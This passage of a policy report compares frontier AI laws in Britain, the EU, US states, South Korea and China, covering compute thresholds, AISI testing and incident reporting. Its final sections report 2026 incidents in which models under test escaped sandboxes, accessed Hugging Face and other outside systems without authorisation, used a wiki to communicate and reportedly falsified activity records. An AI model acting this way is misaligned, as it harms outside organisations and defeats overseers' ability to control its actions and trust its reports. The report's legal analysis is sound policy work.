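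By February 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was defending the lack of a statute. In evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that existing laws on privacy, equality and online safety already applied to AI, and that government regulates better when it looks for specific harms and closes specific gaps. His main example was chatbots, some of which fell outside the Online Safety Act. He conceded that most regulators check compliance only after a product is released.

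Baroness Chakrabarti, a committee member, contrasted this with medicines, which need approval in advance. Narayan replied that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". The comparison is awkward for his case, because California's expert group had used the internet as its example of a technology that policymakers secured too late. Looking for gaps one harm at a time also works better for harms that people have already suffered, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, than for an AI-assisted pandemic, which nobody can report until it has happened.

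Narayan had softened a little by 8 July, when he told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Later that month Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments (Ball, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, 2026). He abolished the technology department, and in September ministers admitted that parts of it had still not been reassigned (Koopman, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, 2026). Narayan kept the AI brief and began attending Cabinet. But Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which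 risks they should cover.

### What the institute can do by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results, for models that were already public, in May 2024. Its *Fourth progress report* lists four areas of testing: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the strength of a model's safeguards, and autonomous systems. AISI publicly released its testing software, Inspect. It now also tests many models before release, so developers can fix the weaknesses it finds before millions of people have access.

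Some of the published findings are uncomfortable for the companies. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, told Narayan that testers had got past the safeguards of every system covered in AISI's December 2025 report. A year later, AISI found that two OpenAI tools had beaten its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). AISI measures what a model can do, but auditors in Illinois will not be required to.

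AISI's weakness is that it has no legal powers over the companies. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) named three things that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee: access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, and action when the public and company assessments of a model differ. If AISI's testers concluded that a new model would seriously help someone attack a power grid, and the developer disagreed, AISI could argue with the company, warn ministers and publish its findings, but it could not delay the release, order a safeguard or impose a fine.

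### Losing access and getting it back

In February Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI's access to models before release was unparalleled, and that he saw no reason to change its legal design. But in September Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, the first time it had left the institute out, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

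Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models on 22 September. The White House had asked both companies to withhold the models from AISI until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official defended the request by saying that the companies were American.

On 12 October the British government announced that AISI would keep its early access after all. Stan reported that Narayan was "very confident" AISI could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". On 3 December a Foreign Office minister, answering a question about Anthropic, said that AISI continued to test the world's most capable models before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA: Anthropic*, 2026).

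A British statute would have helped only partly in September. If Parliament had banned the sale of models that AISI had not tested, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to defy the White House or launch later in Britain than elsewhere. AISI would have seen the models before British customers used them, which it could not require under the voluntary system. But British companies would have waited for tools their foreign competitors already had.

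### Parliament asks for a law

Pressure for legislation grew after the summer's laboratory incidents. On 4 September Onwurah asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough, in a letter published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). A few days later the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to a sceptical commentary in UnHerd (2026), Sobel wanted controls that would prohibit developing superintelligent systems.

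Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both houses. The committee's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, calls for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee wants to ban the most dangerous uses of AI, regulate others according to risk, and stop developers from passing liability to the businesses that use their systems. Its main concerns are discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy, and its examples include sexual deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. So the proposed law would be closer to the broad EU AI Act than to California's SB 53. The government missed the deadline for a reply and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

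The business committee's November report deals more directly with frontier models. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that Britain has not defined limits on acceptable risk, and neither have the EU or the American states. Other gaps include weak control over models that companies use internally and the lack of powers to see models, to require incident reports, and to restrict or halt deployment. The EU has given the Commission versions of the first and last of these powers, and the US state laws require some incident reports.

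People who want a law disagree about what should happen to AISI. ControlAI wants to turn it into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* favours a narrow bill on frontier safety but would keep AISI out of enforcement, because becoming a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical body. That risk is real, because a company that shows its testers an embarrassing weakness to get help may be less open if the same people can fine it. A separate regulator, as the human rights committee proposes, would reduce the risk, though companies would still wonder what AISI passed on to it.

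### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had been planning since at least September to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that AI might be approaching a "tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. AISI had briefed him on the danger and published its letter at his request. In the letter, AISI warned that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

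His remedy is a "Manchester Compact", which the G20 would agree in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

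Burnham also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. In his statement, he calls for urgent international agreement but does not mention a British AI bill, although no British law yet requires frontier developers to do what the second and third guardrails describe. He promises to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. An energy company would have to report a serious AI-assisted attack under the bill, but the developer of the model used in it would not.

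The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, was blunter on 6 December. Constantin reported that he rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release, argued that no single country could pass such a law, and said Britain might lose access to frontier models if it tried. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a regulator. Days before Reynolds's remarks, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, answered Reynolds that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

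Byrne is right about the law, since the EU's duties apply to any provider that sells there, wherever it is based. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also all signed the EU's Code of Practice when they could have left the market, which weakens Reynolds's prediction. But Britain is a much smaller market than the EU, and most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a British threat to exclude them would put less pressure on them.

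Waiting for other countries also has risks. In 2024, Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international agreement on the subject. When Narayan gave evidence in February 2026, neither Britain nor any other signatory had ratified it. Even if the Manchester Compact succeeded, Britain would probably need to pass a statute before anyone could enforce it against a company in a British court.

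Stuart Russell, one of the computer scientists who backed SB 1047, has described an AI chief executive who expected no serious regulation before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. This is one person's forecast, reported secondhand. The EU and California have since passed binding laws without such a disaster, but those laws refute the forecast only if rules that leave most safety decisions to the companies count as serious regulation. Britain fits the forecast better so far because it has no frontier AI statute.

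### South Korea, China and Britain compared

Suppose a foreign company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the model has expert skill in virology. South Korea would require the company to assess and reduce the risks if the model met the law's other two conditions, but the company could release it without approval. China would require a security assessment for a public chatbot built on the model, and the assessment would concentrate on what the chatbot says. In Britain, AISI might well find the dangerous skill before release, but the company could release the model anyway.

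| | South Korea | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding act, with most fines deferred for at least a year | Binding rules for public services; only guidance on catastrophic risks | No frontier statute; voluntary agreements alongside general law |
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, the most advanced technology and potentially serious effects | Offering a service to the public, with an assessment if it could sway opinion | A company's consent to testing |
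| Risks covered | Life, physical safety and fundamental rights | Mainly content, discrimination and privacy; weapons and loss of control in guidance | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, weak safeguards and autonomy |
| Outside checking | Company sends its results to the ministry | Security assessment and filing; officials can inspect | Government experts test models before release |
| Penalty | Up to 30 million won, for example for disobeying an order | Suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws | None for refusing a test |

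## Which developers and models fall outside the laws

The EU, the three US states and South Korea all use training compute to pick out the models that need special safety measures, but the EU's threshold is a tenth of the others. The laws also differ on whether a company's revenue matters and on how they treat models that a developer gives away or another company modifies. A developer can therefore have heavy duties for a model in one place and none in another.

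| | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^23 operations for basic duties, more than 10^25 for safety duties | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus two further conditions |
| Revenue | No threshold | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | No threshold for safety duties |
| Place of business | Irrelevant if the model is on the EU market | Irrelevant if the model is available in the state | Irrelevant, but many foreign firms need a local representative |
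| Free release of weights | Exempt from some paperwork up to 10^25 | No exemption | No exemption |
| Another company's model | Modifier becomes responsible above one third of the original compute | Original training and later changes both count | Both count if the change is substantial |

The three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, as Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its headquarters. New York limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts universities engaged in academic research. California's SB 53 has neither provision, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

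A foreign developer can stay outside the EU's rules if it clearly excludes its model from the European market. If a European company then builds the model into a product anyway, that company takes on the provider's duties, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

### Four invented developers

Suppose that four developers offer their models in all of these places, and that the New York and Illinois laws have taken effect.

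| Developer | EU | California, New York, Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with a model of 3 × 10^25 operations | All safety duties, unless it proves an exception | None | No safety duties |
| Start-up with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations and $400 million in revenue | All safety duties, unless it proves an exception | Basic facts and incident reports, but no framework or audit | Safety duties if the model meets the other two conditions |
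| Foreign laboratory that gives away the weights of a model of 8 × 10^24 operations | Copyright policy and training summary | None | No safety duties |
| Company that adds 3.5 × 10^25 operations to another firm's model of 7 × 10^25 | All safety duties, unless it proves an exception | Frontier developer, with duties that depend on revenue | Safety duties if the change is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions |

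The first firm would have no obligations under the state laws even if it earned $20 billion a year. In Europe it could seek an exception by arguing that its model is far less advanced than the leading ones, which is plausible when other developers have used more than ten times as much compute. The European Commission does not accept a company's safeguards as grounds for an exception, because the company still has to manage the underlying risk.

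The start-up's position under the state laws could change even if its model stayed the same. If a company with $150 million in revenue took control of it, their combined revenue of $550 million would make it a large frontier developer. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so if the start-up's own revenue jumped to $900 million in 2027, the heavier duties would begin only in 2028. It could train several new models before then.

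The European Commission would refuse the foreign laboratory its European exemption if the licence barred commercial use or required separate permission from companies with a very large number of users. The laboratory would also lose the exemption if its next model used 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The state laws make no exception for free weights, but a laboratory that gives its models away may earn so little from them that it never has to write a safety framework, even with a model of 2 × 10^26 operations.

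The fourth company is responsible in Europe because it modified the model with half as much compute as the original developer used, which is above the threshold of one third. If it could not find out or estimate the original developer's compute, the European Commission would instead apply a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is one seventh as high. An original developer that keeps its compute secret can thus leave its customers with more legal duties.

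The one-third rule also leaves a gap. If a company added 2.5 × 10^24 operations to the free model in the third example, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, above the threshold for safety duties. But the company would have added slightly less than one third of the computation used to train the original model, so it would normally not count as the provider, and the original laboratory's own model would still be below the threshold. Nobody would have the safety duties unless the Commission decided that the change was significant.

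The state laws set no minimum for modifications. If a company adds a small amount of training to a model already above the 10^26 threshold, it is unclear whether the company has trained a frontier model or only adjusted one.

### How many models and companies the laws cover

Article 52 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not appear to have done so. The available counts are outside estimates. Epoch AI estimated that at least 201 models were above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 when the guidelines appeared in July 2025, and that another 126 might have been, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

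By mid-2025, Epoch AI had listed 33 models above the higher threshold of 10^25, from 12 developers including Mistral, Huawei, ByteDance and Saudi Aramco. It could not rule out 22 more. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. More than 50 have therefore probably passed it by now, though some of the older ones are no longer on sale.

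Of the 33, only Grok-3 and, much less certainly, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring still put the number at "only a handful". The true figure is probably higher. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At March 2026 rental prices, a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost less than 2 percent of that sum, so the leading developers can afford to pass the threshold many times over.

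Few companies have trained a model at that level so far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that no developer headquartered in any of the places it studied had done so by 30 July. Those places included the EU, Britain, South Korea, Japan and Canada, and the paper placed both Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere below the threshold. That leaves mainly American and Chinese companies. The full state duties apply only to those that also have more than $500 million in revenue, probably fewer than ten. In South Korea, the government's own count in January 2026 was zero.

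All these counts are rough, because most developers do not publish their training compute. When Epoch AI has too little information about a model's training, it infers the compute from test scores. It checked this method and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated that OpenAI used 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4.5. With an error of that size in either direction, the true figure could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26, so nobody outside OpenAI can be sure which side of the US threshold the model is on.

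### Why compute is a fading measure

Training compute is still a workable legal test partly because developers can estimate it from a model's size and data. For many language models, the European Commission accepts the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Increasing either the number of parameters or the amount of training data tends to make a model more capable.

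The Commission allows an error of 30 percent in compute estimates, so a developer could report 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. This error matters only near a threshold, but three other developments make compute a less reliable guide to danger at every level.

First, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given capability. If they improve threefold each year, the low end of the estimates in *The Closing Window*, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. At the high end, sixtyfold a year, the same reduction would happen in less than seven months. The range is so wide that no legislator could set a schedule of future thresholds with much confidence.

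Distillation has a more sudden effect. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model, and a competitor uses that model's answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model may gain much of the large one's skill in a narrow area, yet it falls below every law's threshold for safety duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a developer must count the operations it used to generate private training data, including answers it threw away, but not the operations used to train the larger model. Counting those as well would put nearly every distilled model in the upper tier, including many weak ones.

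None of the thresholds counts the computing a model uses when it works on a problem, although using more can improve the results. The supply of computing for this purpose is growing fast. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. These figures do not show how much more dangerous any model has become. But a user with a large budget may now be able to use a model below the threshold to get results that once required a model above it.

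The EU's law handles these changes best because the Commission can also place models below the threshold in the upper tier, though its small staff must first notice them.

### Who can change the thresholds

The Commission can change the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 itself, and in July 2025 France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision. That October, the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre (2025), announced six expert reports on classifying models, including one on compute thresholds.

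*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the European Commission's priorities for 2026. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The threshold was still 10^25 in the Commission's edition of the Act as of 27 July 2026.

The delay is partly due to there being reasons both to raise the threshold and to lower it. The Act compares models with the most advanced ones, and the European Commission says this level is not fixed, which is a reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they allow models to gain dangerous skills with less computing power.

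In the United States, the thresholds are written into the statutes, so changing them would ordinarily take a new act. California's Department of Technology can only advise on changes. According to Crowell & Moring, a federal executive order on a voluntary scheme for frontier models sets no threshold and leaves the decision on which models are covered to the director of the National Security Agency. South Korea's government sets its threshold by decree and could change it without the National Assembly. None of these governments appears to have changed its threshold yet.

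### Narrow or wide coverage

Some of the reasons for covering few models are practical. Large developers can easily pay for frameworks and tests, and a regulator can get to know a handful of companies well. Small companies are also less likely to oppose a law that doesn't cover them.

Narrow coverage also directs attention to the models where new dangers tend to appear first. Since it began testing, AISI has seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models of April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. (A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and controls access.)

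The difficulty is that other developers catch up within months. AISI found in the summer of 2026 that the best models with downloadable weights were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. The gap was previously six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Epoch AI estimated the hacking gap at six to seven months. For general capability, it found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

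These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. By that estimate, a four-month gap would be nearly eight months. Even so, an open model could match a closed one before the closed model's developer had finished its first yearly audit in Illinois.

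An open model can trail the leaders and still fall under some of these laws. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models, which are among the strongest with open weights. Epoch AI estimated that training Z.ai's earlier GLM-4-Plus took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the EU's threshold but about a third of the one in the American state laws. The EU's safety duties therefore probably apply to Z.ai's newer models if they are on the European market. Whether the state laws also apply depends on how much more compute Z.ai has used since.

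Open release has benefits, and the dispute over it is partly about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capable model. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that one defensive system can stop millions of attacks, and his company used a GLM model to help defend itself in one of the summer's incidents. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI replied in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its methods in a week. His argument is stronger for the most dangerous skills, because open release can't be undone.

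AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can repair weaknesses. This supports starting with narrow laws if the companies they cover disclose dangerous abilities early enough for others to act. It does little to justify stopping there, because the same abilities may soon be available from a developer with no duty to test for them. *California SB 53* (2025) itself acknowledges that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

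Legislators could extend a few light duties to more developers, as California did with incident reports. A similar rule could require developers of models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to run a short test for weapons and hacking skills before releasing the weights. It would cost far more to enforce than the present law, and distilled models could still fall below its threshold.

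## How the laws met the laboratory incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The OpenAI models accessed systems at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and an Anthropic model accessed those of three other organisations. Hugging Face reported an intrusion, and OpenAI disclosed its part the following week, on 21 July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026).

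No deaths or injuries are known, so these were near misses compared with the mass casualties the frontier laws aim to prevent. Both companies were large enough for the laws to cover them, but it was much less clear whether the laws applied to models still in testing or required a company to report an event that had injured nobody.

### The first European information requests

The European Commission first used its new powers on 24 August, three weeks after they took effect. It sent providers of general-purpose models letters titled "Simple request for information". Providers of upper-tier models also received questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers.

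Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered:

- how a company protects its models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside;
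- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions. She said some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but others had not because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the summer's incidents. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that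 the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

If a company ignores such a letter, the Commission sends a second one, and can fine the company if it ignores that too. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced a finding or a fine against either company. The letters were still useful because they let the AI Office question the companies without first proving that they had broken the law.

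### Whether the AI Act reaches a model under test

The Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (张, 2026) traces the dispute over unreleased models to how three definitions in the AI Act combine. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still in research or development. A provider is a company that places a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. A company is therefore arguably not yet the provider of a model it has only tested, and nobody would have the duties in Articles 53 and 55 for that model.

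Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service if the agent escaped during development.

A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, the official said, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". The Commission compares this situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

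The lawyers have the stronger argument on the definitions, because a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. But other parts of the Act support the Commission's position. Article 55 covers risks that arise from developing a model, and Article 52 may require a company to notify the Commission before its model exists. A lawyer could reply that these rules apply only to companies that intend to release the model.

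The facts of OpenAI's case may also help the Commission. PYMNTS described the models as pre-release, but a California State Assembly document quotes a Politico article in which Hugging Face said one of two models was already public. If OpenAI was offering that model in the EU, it was already the provider, and the exclusion for models not yet on the market would not apply. The Commission could then argue that further testing created risks OpenAI had to assess under Article 55. That argument would not work for a model a laboratory had never released.

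Even if the courts accept the Commission's position, the Act would become enforceable against a laboratory testing an unreleased model only after the model had escaped and affected the EU market. If the test network were poorly isolated, the AI Office could not require better isolation beforehand. The prospect of a fine might make the laboratory more careful, but for unreleased models the Act would work much like a reactive safety rule.

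### What OpenAI reported in Europe

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office, but it is less certain that the Act required it to. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
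- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The intrusion caused no known death, and Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital. The case for a duty to report it would probably rest on harm to property, or on data protection law if the models had reached personal data. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

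OpenAI was less forthcoming about two other episodes. In September, independent researchers said its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the more serious allegations. The Commission confirmed it had received no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

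The other episode involved a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used to communicate. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, wrote that the company had reported the episode, but Euractiv stated ten days later that it had not. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly. The wording gives that reading some support, since neither episode clearly led to any of the four outcomes.

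Hennis points out that near misses appear three times in the Code of Practice but nowhere in the Act. Companies that signed the Code must consider near misses when identifying risks, updating their report on a model or reassessing their safety framework, but the Code creates no separate duty to report a near miss to the AI Office.

### California's four definitions

SB 53 requires a report only if an event fits one of its four definitions of a critical safety incident. The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face intrusion.

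| Definition | The intrusion | Report due? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, causing death or injury | No known death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm near the act's threshold | No |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but no injury is known | No |
| Deception of the developer that materially increases catastrophic risk | Some evidence of deception, but the increase in risk is debatable | Doubtful |

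LawAI, a legal research organisation, also found that only the definition on deception might apply. It thought the intrusion might meet parts of that definition, but was much less sure that it met all of it. Mission Local reported that an independent investigation by METR, an AI research nonprofit, found that the agents had falsified some records of their activity. The definition excludes deception that a test was designed to provoke, but OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so the exclusion probably does not apply.

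The deception must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, which is harder to prove. A prosecutor could argue that models that would hide their actions and break into another company are more likely to cause a disaster. OpenAI could reply that the incident did not make mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage more likely.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He spoke before METR published its investigation, the main public evidence of deception, on 26 August. The state does not appear to have changed its view since.

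The case for reporting Anthropic's incident looks weaker still. Euronews described it as unauthorised access to outside organisations, which alone fits none of the definitions.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said in July that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack. OpenAI made the hack public anyway, but there is no public sign that it filed a report under the act. Outsiders could not easily check whether it did, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law.

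SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as New York first passed it would probably have required a report, because their broader definitions covered some failures of control that raised the risk of critical harm without causing any. The final New York and Illinois laws copy California's definitions, so even if they had been in force, it would have been just as doubtful whether they required a report.

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Constantin reported that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but perhaps not deception that stayed inside the laboratory.

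SB 53 had two other ways to catch the problem earlier. One was the regular summaries of internal-use risk that large developers send to the state. The behaviour behind the intrusion had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. A summary could have alerted officials in time, but only if OpenAI had assessed the behaviour as a catastrophic risk.

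The other was the duty to follow a published safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August its forthcoming Astra model had reached a critical safety threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. If OpenAI's published framework required that pause, SB 53 made it a legal duty. This is a strength of the act, since it can restrain a developer before release and before harm, but only where the developer's own framework requires it.

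### Reporting after the harm

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue from the wording of the AI Act and SB 53 that both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred. They also developed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response, and applied them to ten cases that included cyber-espionage and an alleged plot to use ricin. They did not test the two laws in the same way, so their results do not show what share of incidents each law would miss.

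The wording largely supports Gomez and colleagues. In SB 53, only the definition on deception applies without injury or damage. But they quote the broader definition of weight theft from the whistleblower chapter, which makes the reporting duty seem broader than it is.

Under the AI Act, each of the four outcomes must already have happened. Gomez and colleagues treat fundamental rights as a partial exception, which is fair because a company can breach a legal duty before anyone is visibly hurt. They also note that a developer would struggle to turn that category into something its staff could check for in their data.

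Waiting for harm is a particular problem when the developer can see a danger but can't see the harm it causes. A developer may know within hours that someone has stolen a model's weights, while the harm may happen months later in another country. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose escalating immediately, even without confirmed harm, when a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when someone steals its weights, or when its developer loses control of it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have qualified as a loss of control.

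Other fields already have such rules. Under the World Health Organization's regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox. International aviation rules require near misses to be investigated for lessons, without assigning blame. AI companies might be more willing to report near misses under a similar principle, but it would be hard to apply if the same report could lead to a fine.

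Both AI laws also assess incidents one at a time. EU financial rules, by contrast, require firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause. Under a similar rule, OpenAI might have had to consider the wiki, RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents together if they had the same cause. A regulator might then have recognised a pattern that no single report would show.

A broad duty to report near misses could produce more reports than the AI Office's small staff could read. Requiring companies to report only a short list of events, like the list Gomez and colleagues propose, would limit that burden.

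### What governments did afterwards

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in early autumn as part of a wider investigation into cybersecurity risks from its models (Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). In November he sued the company, saying its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). SB 53 imposes no general duty of care, so a claim about poor safeguards would fit more easily under other laws unless OpenAI had also broken its own framework.

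Other investigators and claimants also used older laws. Bot Mutiny notes that a nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law and that OpenAI called the suit meritless. It also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. A company can therefore face serious legal trouble over an incident that the frontier law did not require it to report.

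New measures followed quickly but placed few binding duties on developers. The table compares them with the Illinois act, which Governor Pritzker signed two weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

| Measure | Date in 2026 | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | 6 July | Compulsory yearly audits for large developers from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | September | Voluntary audits by organisations the state recognises |
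| California's AB 1405 | September | No duty to have an audit; AI auditors must register from 2029 |
| Newsom's order N-9-26 | 18 September | None directly; state agencies must prepare recommendations |
| White House Accord | 29 September | Voluntary commitments |

Under SB 813, if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not decide it. The state has until 1 May 2027 to set criteria for recognising auditors, according to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence and reporting. The two laws could make audits more credible if California later requires them.

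Newsom ordered agencies to implement the audit laws faster and asked for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required audits and a shutdown capability. The recommendations were due on 16 November but were not yet public when Moses wrote around then.

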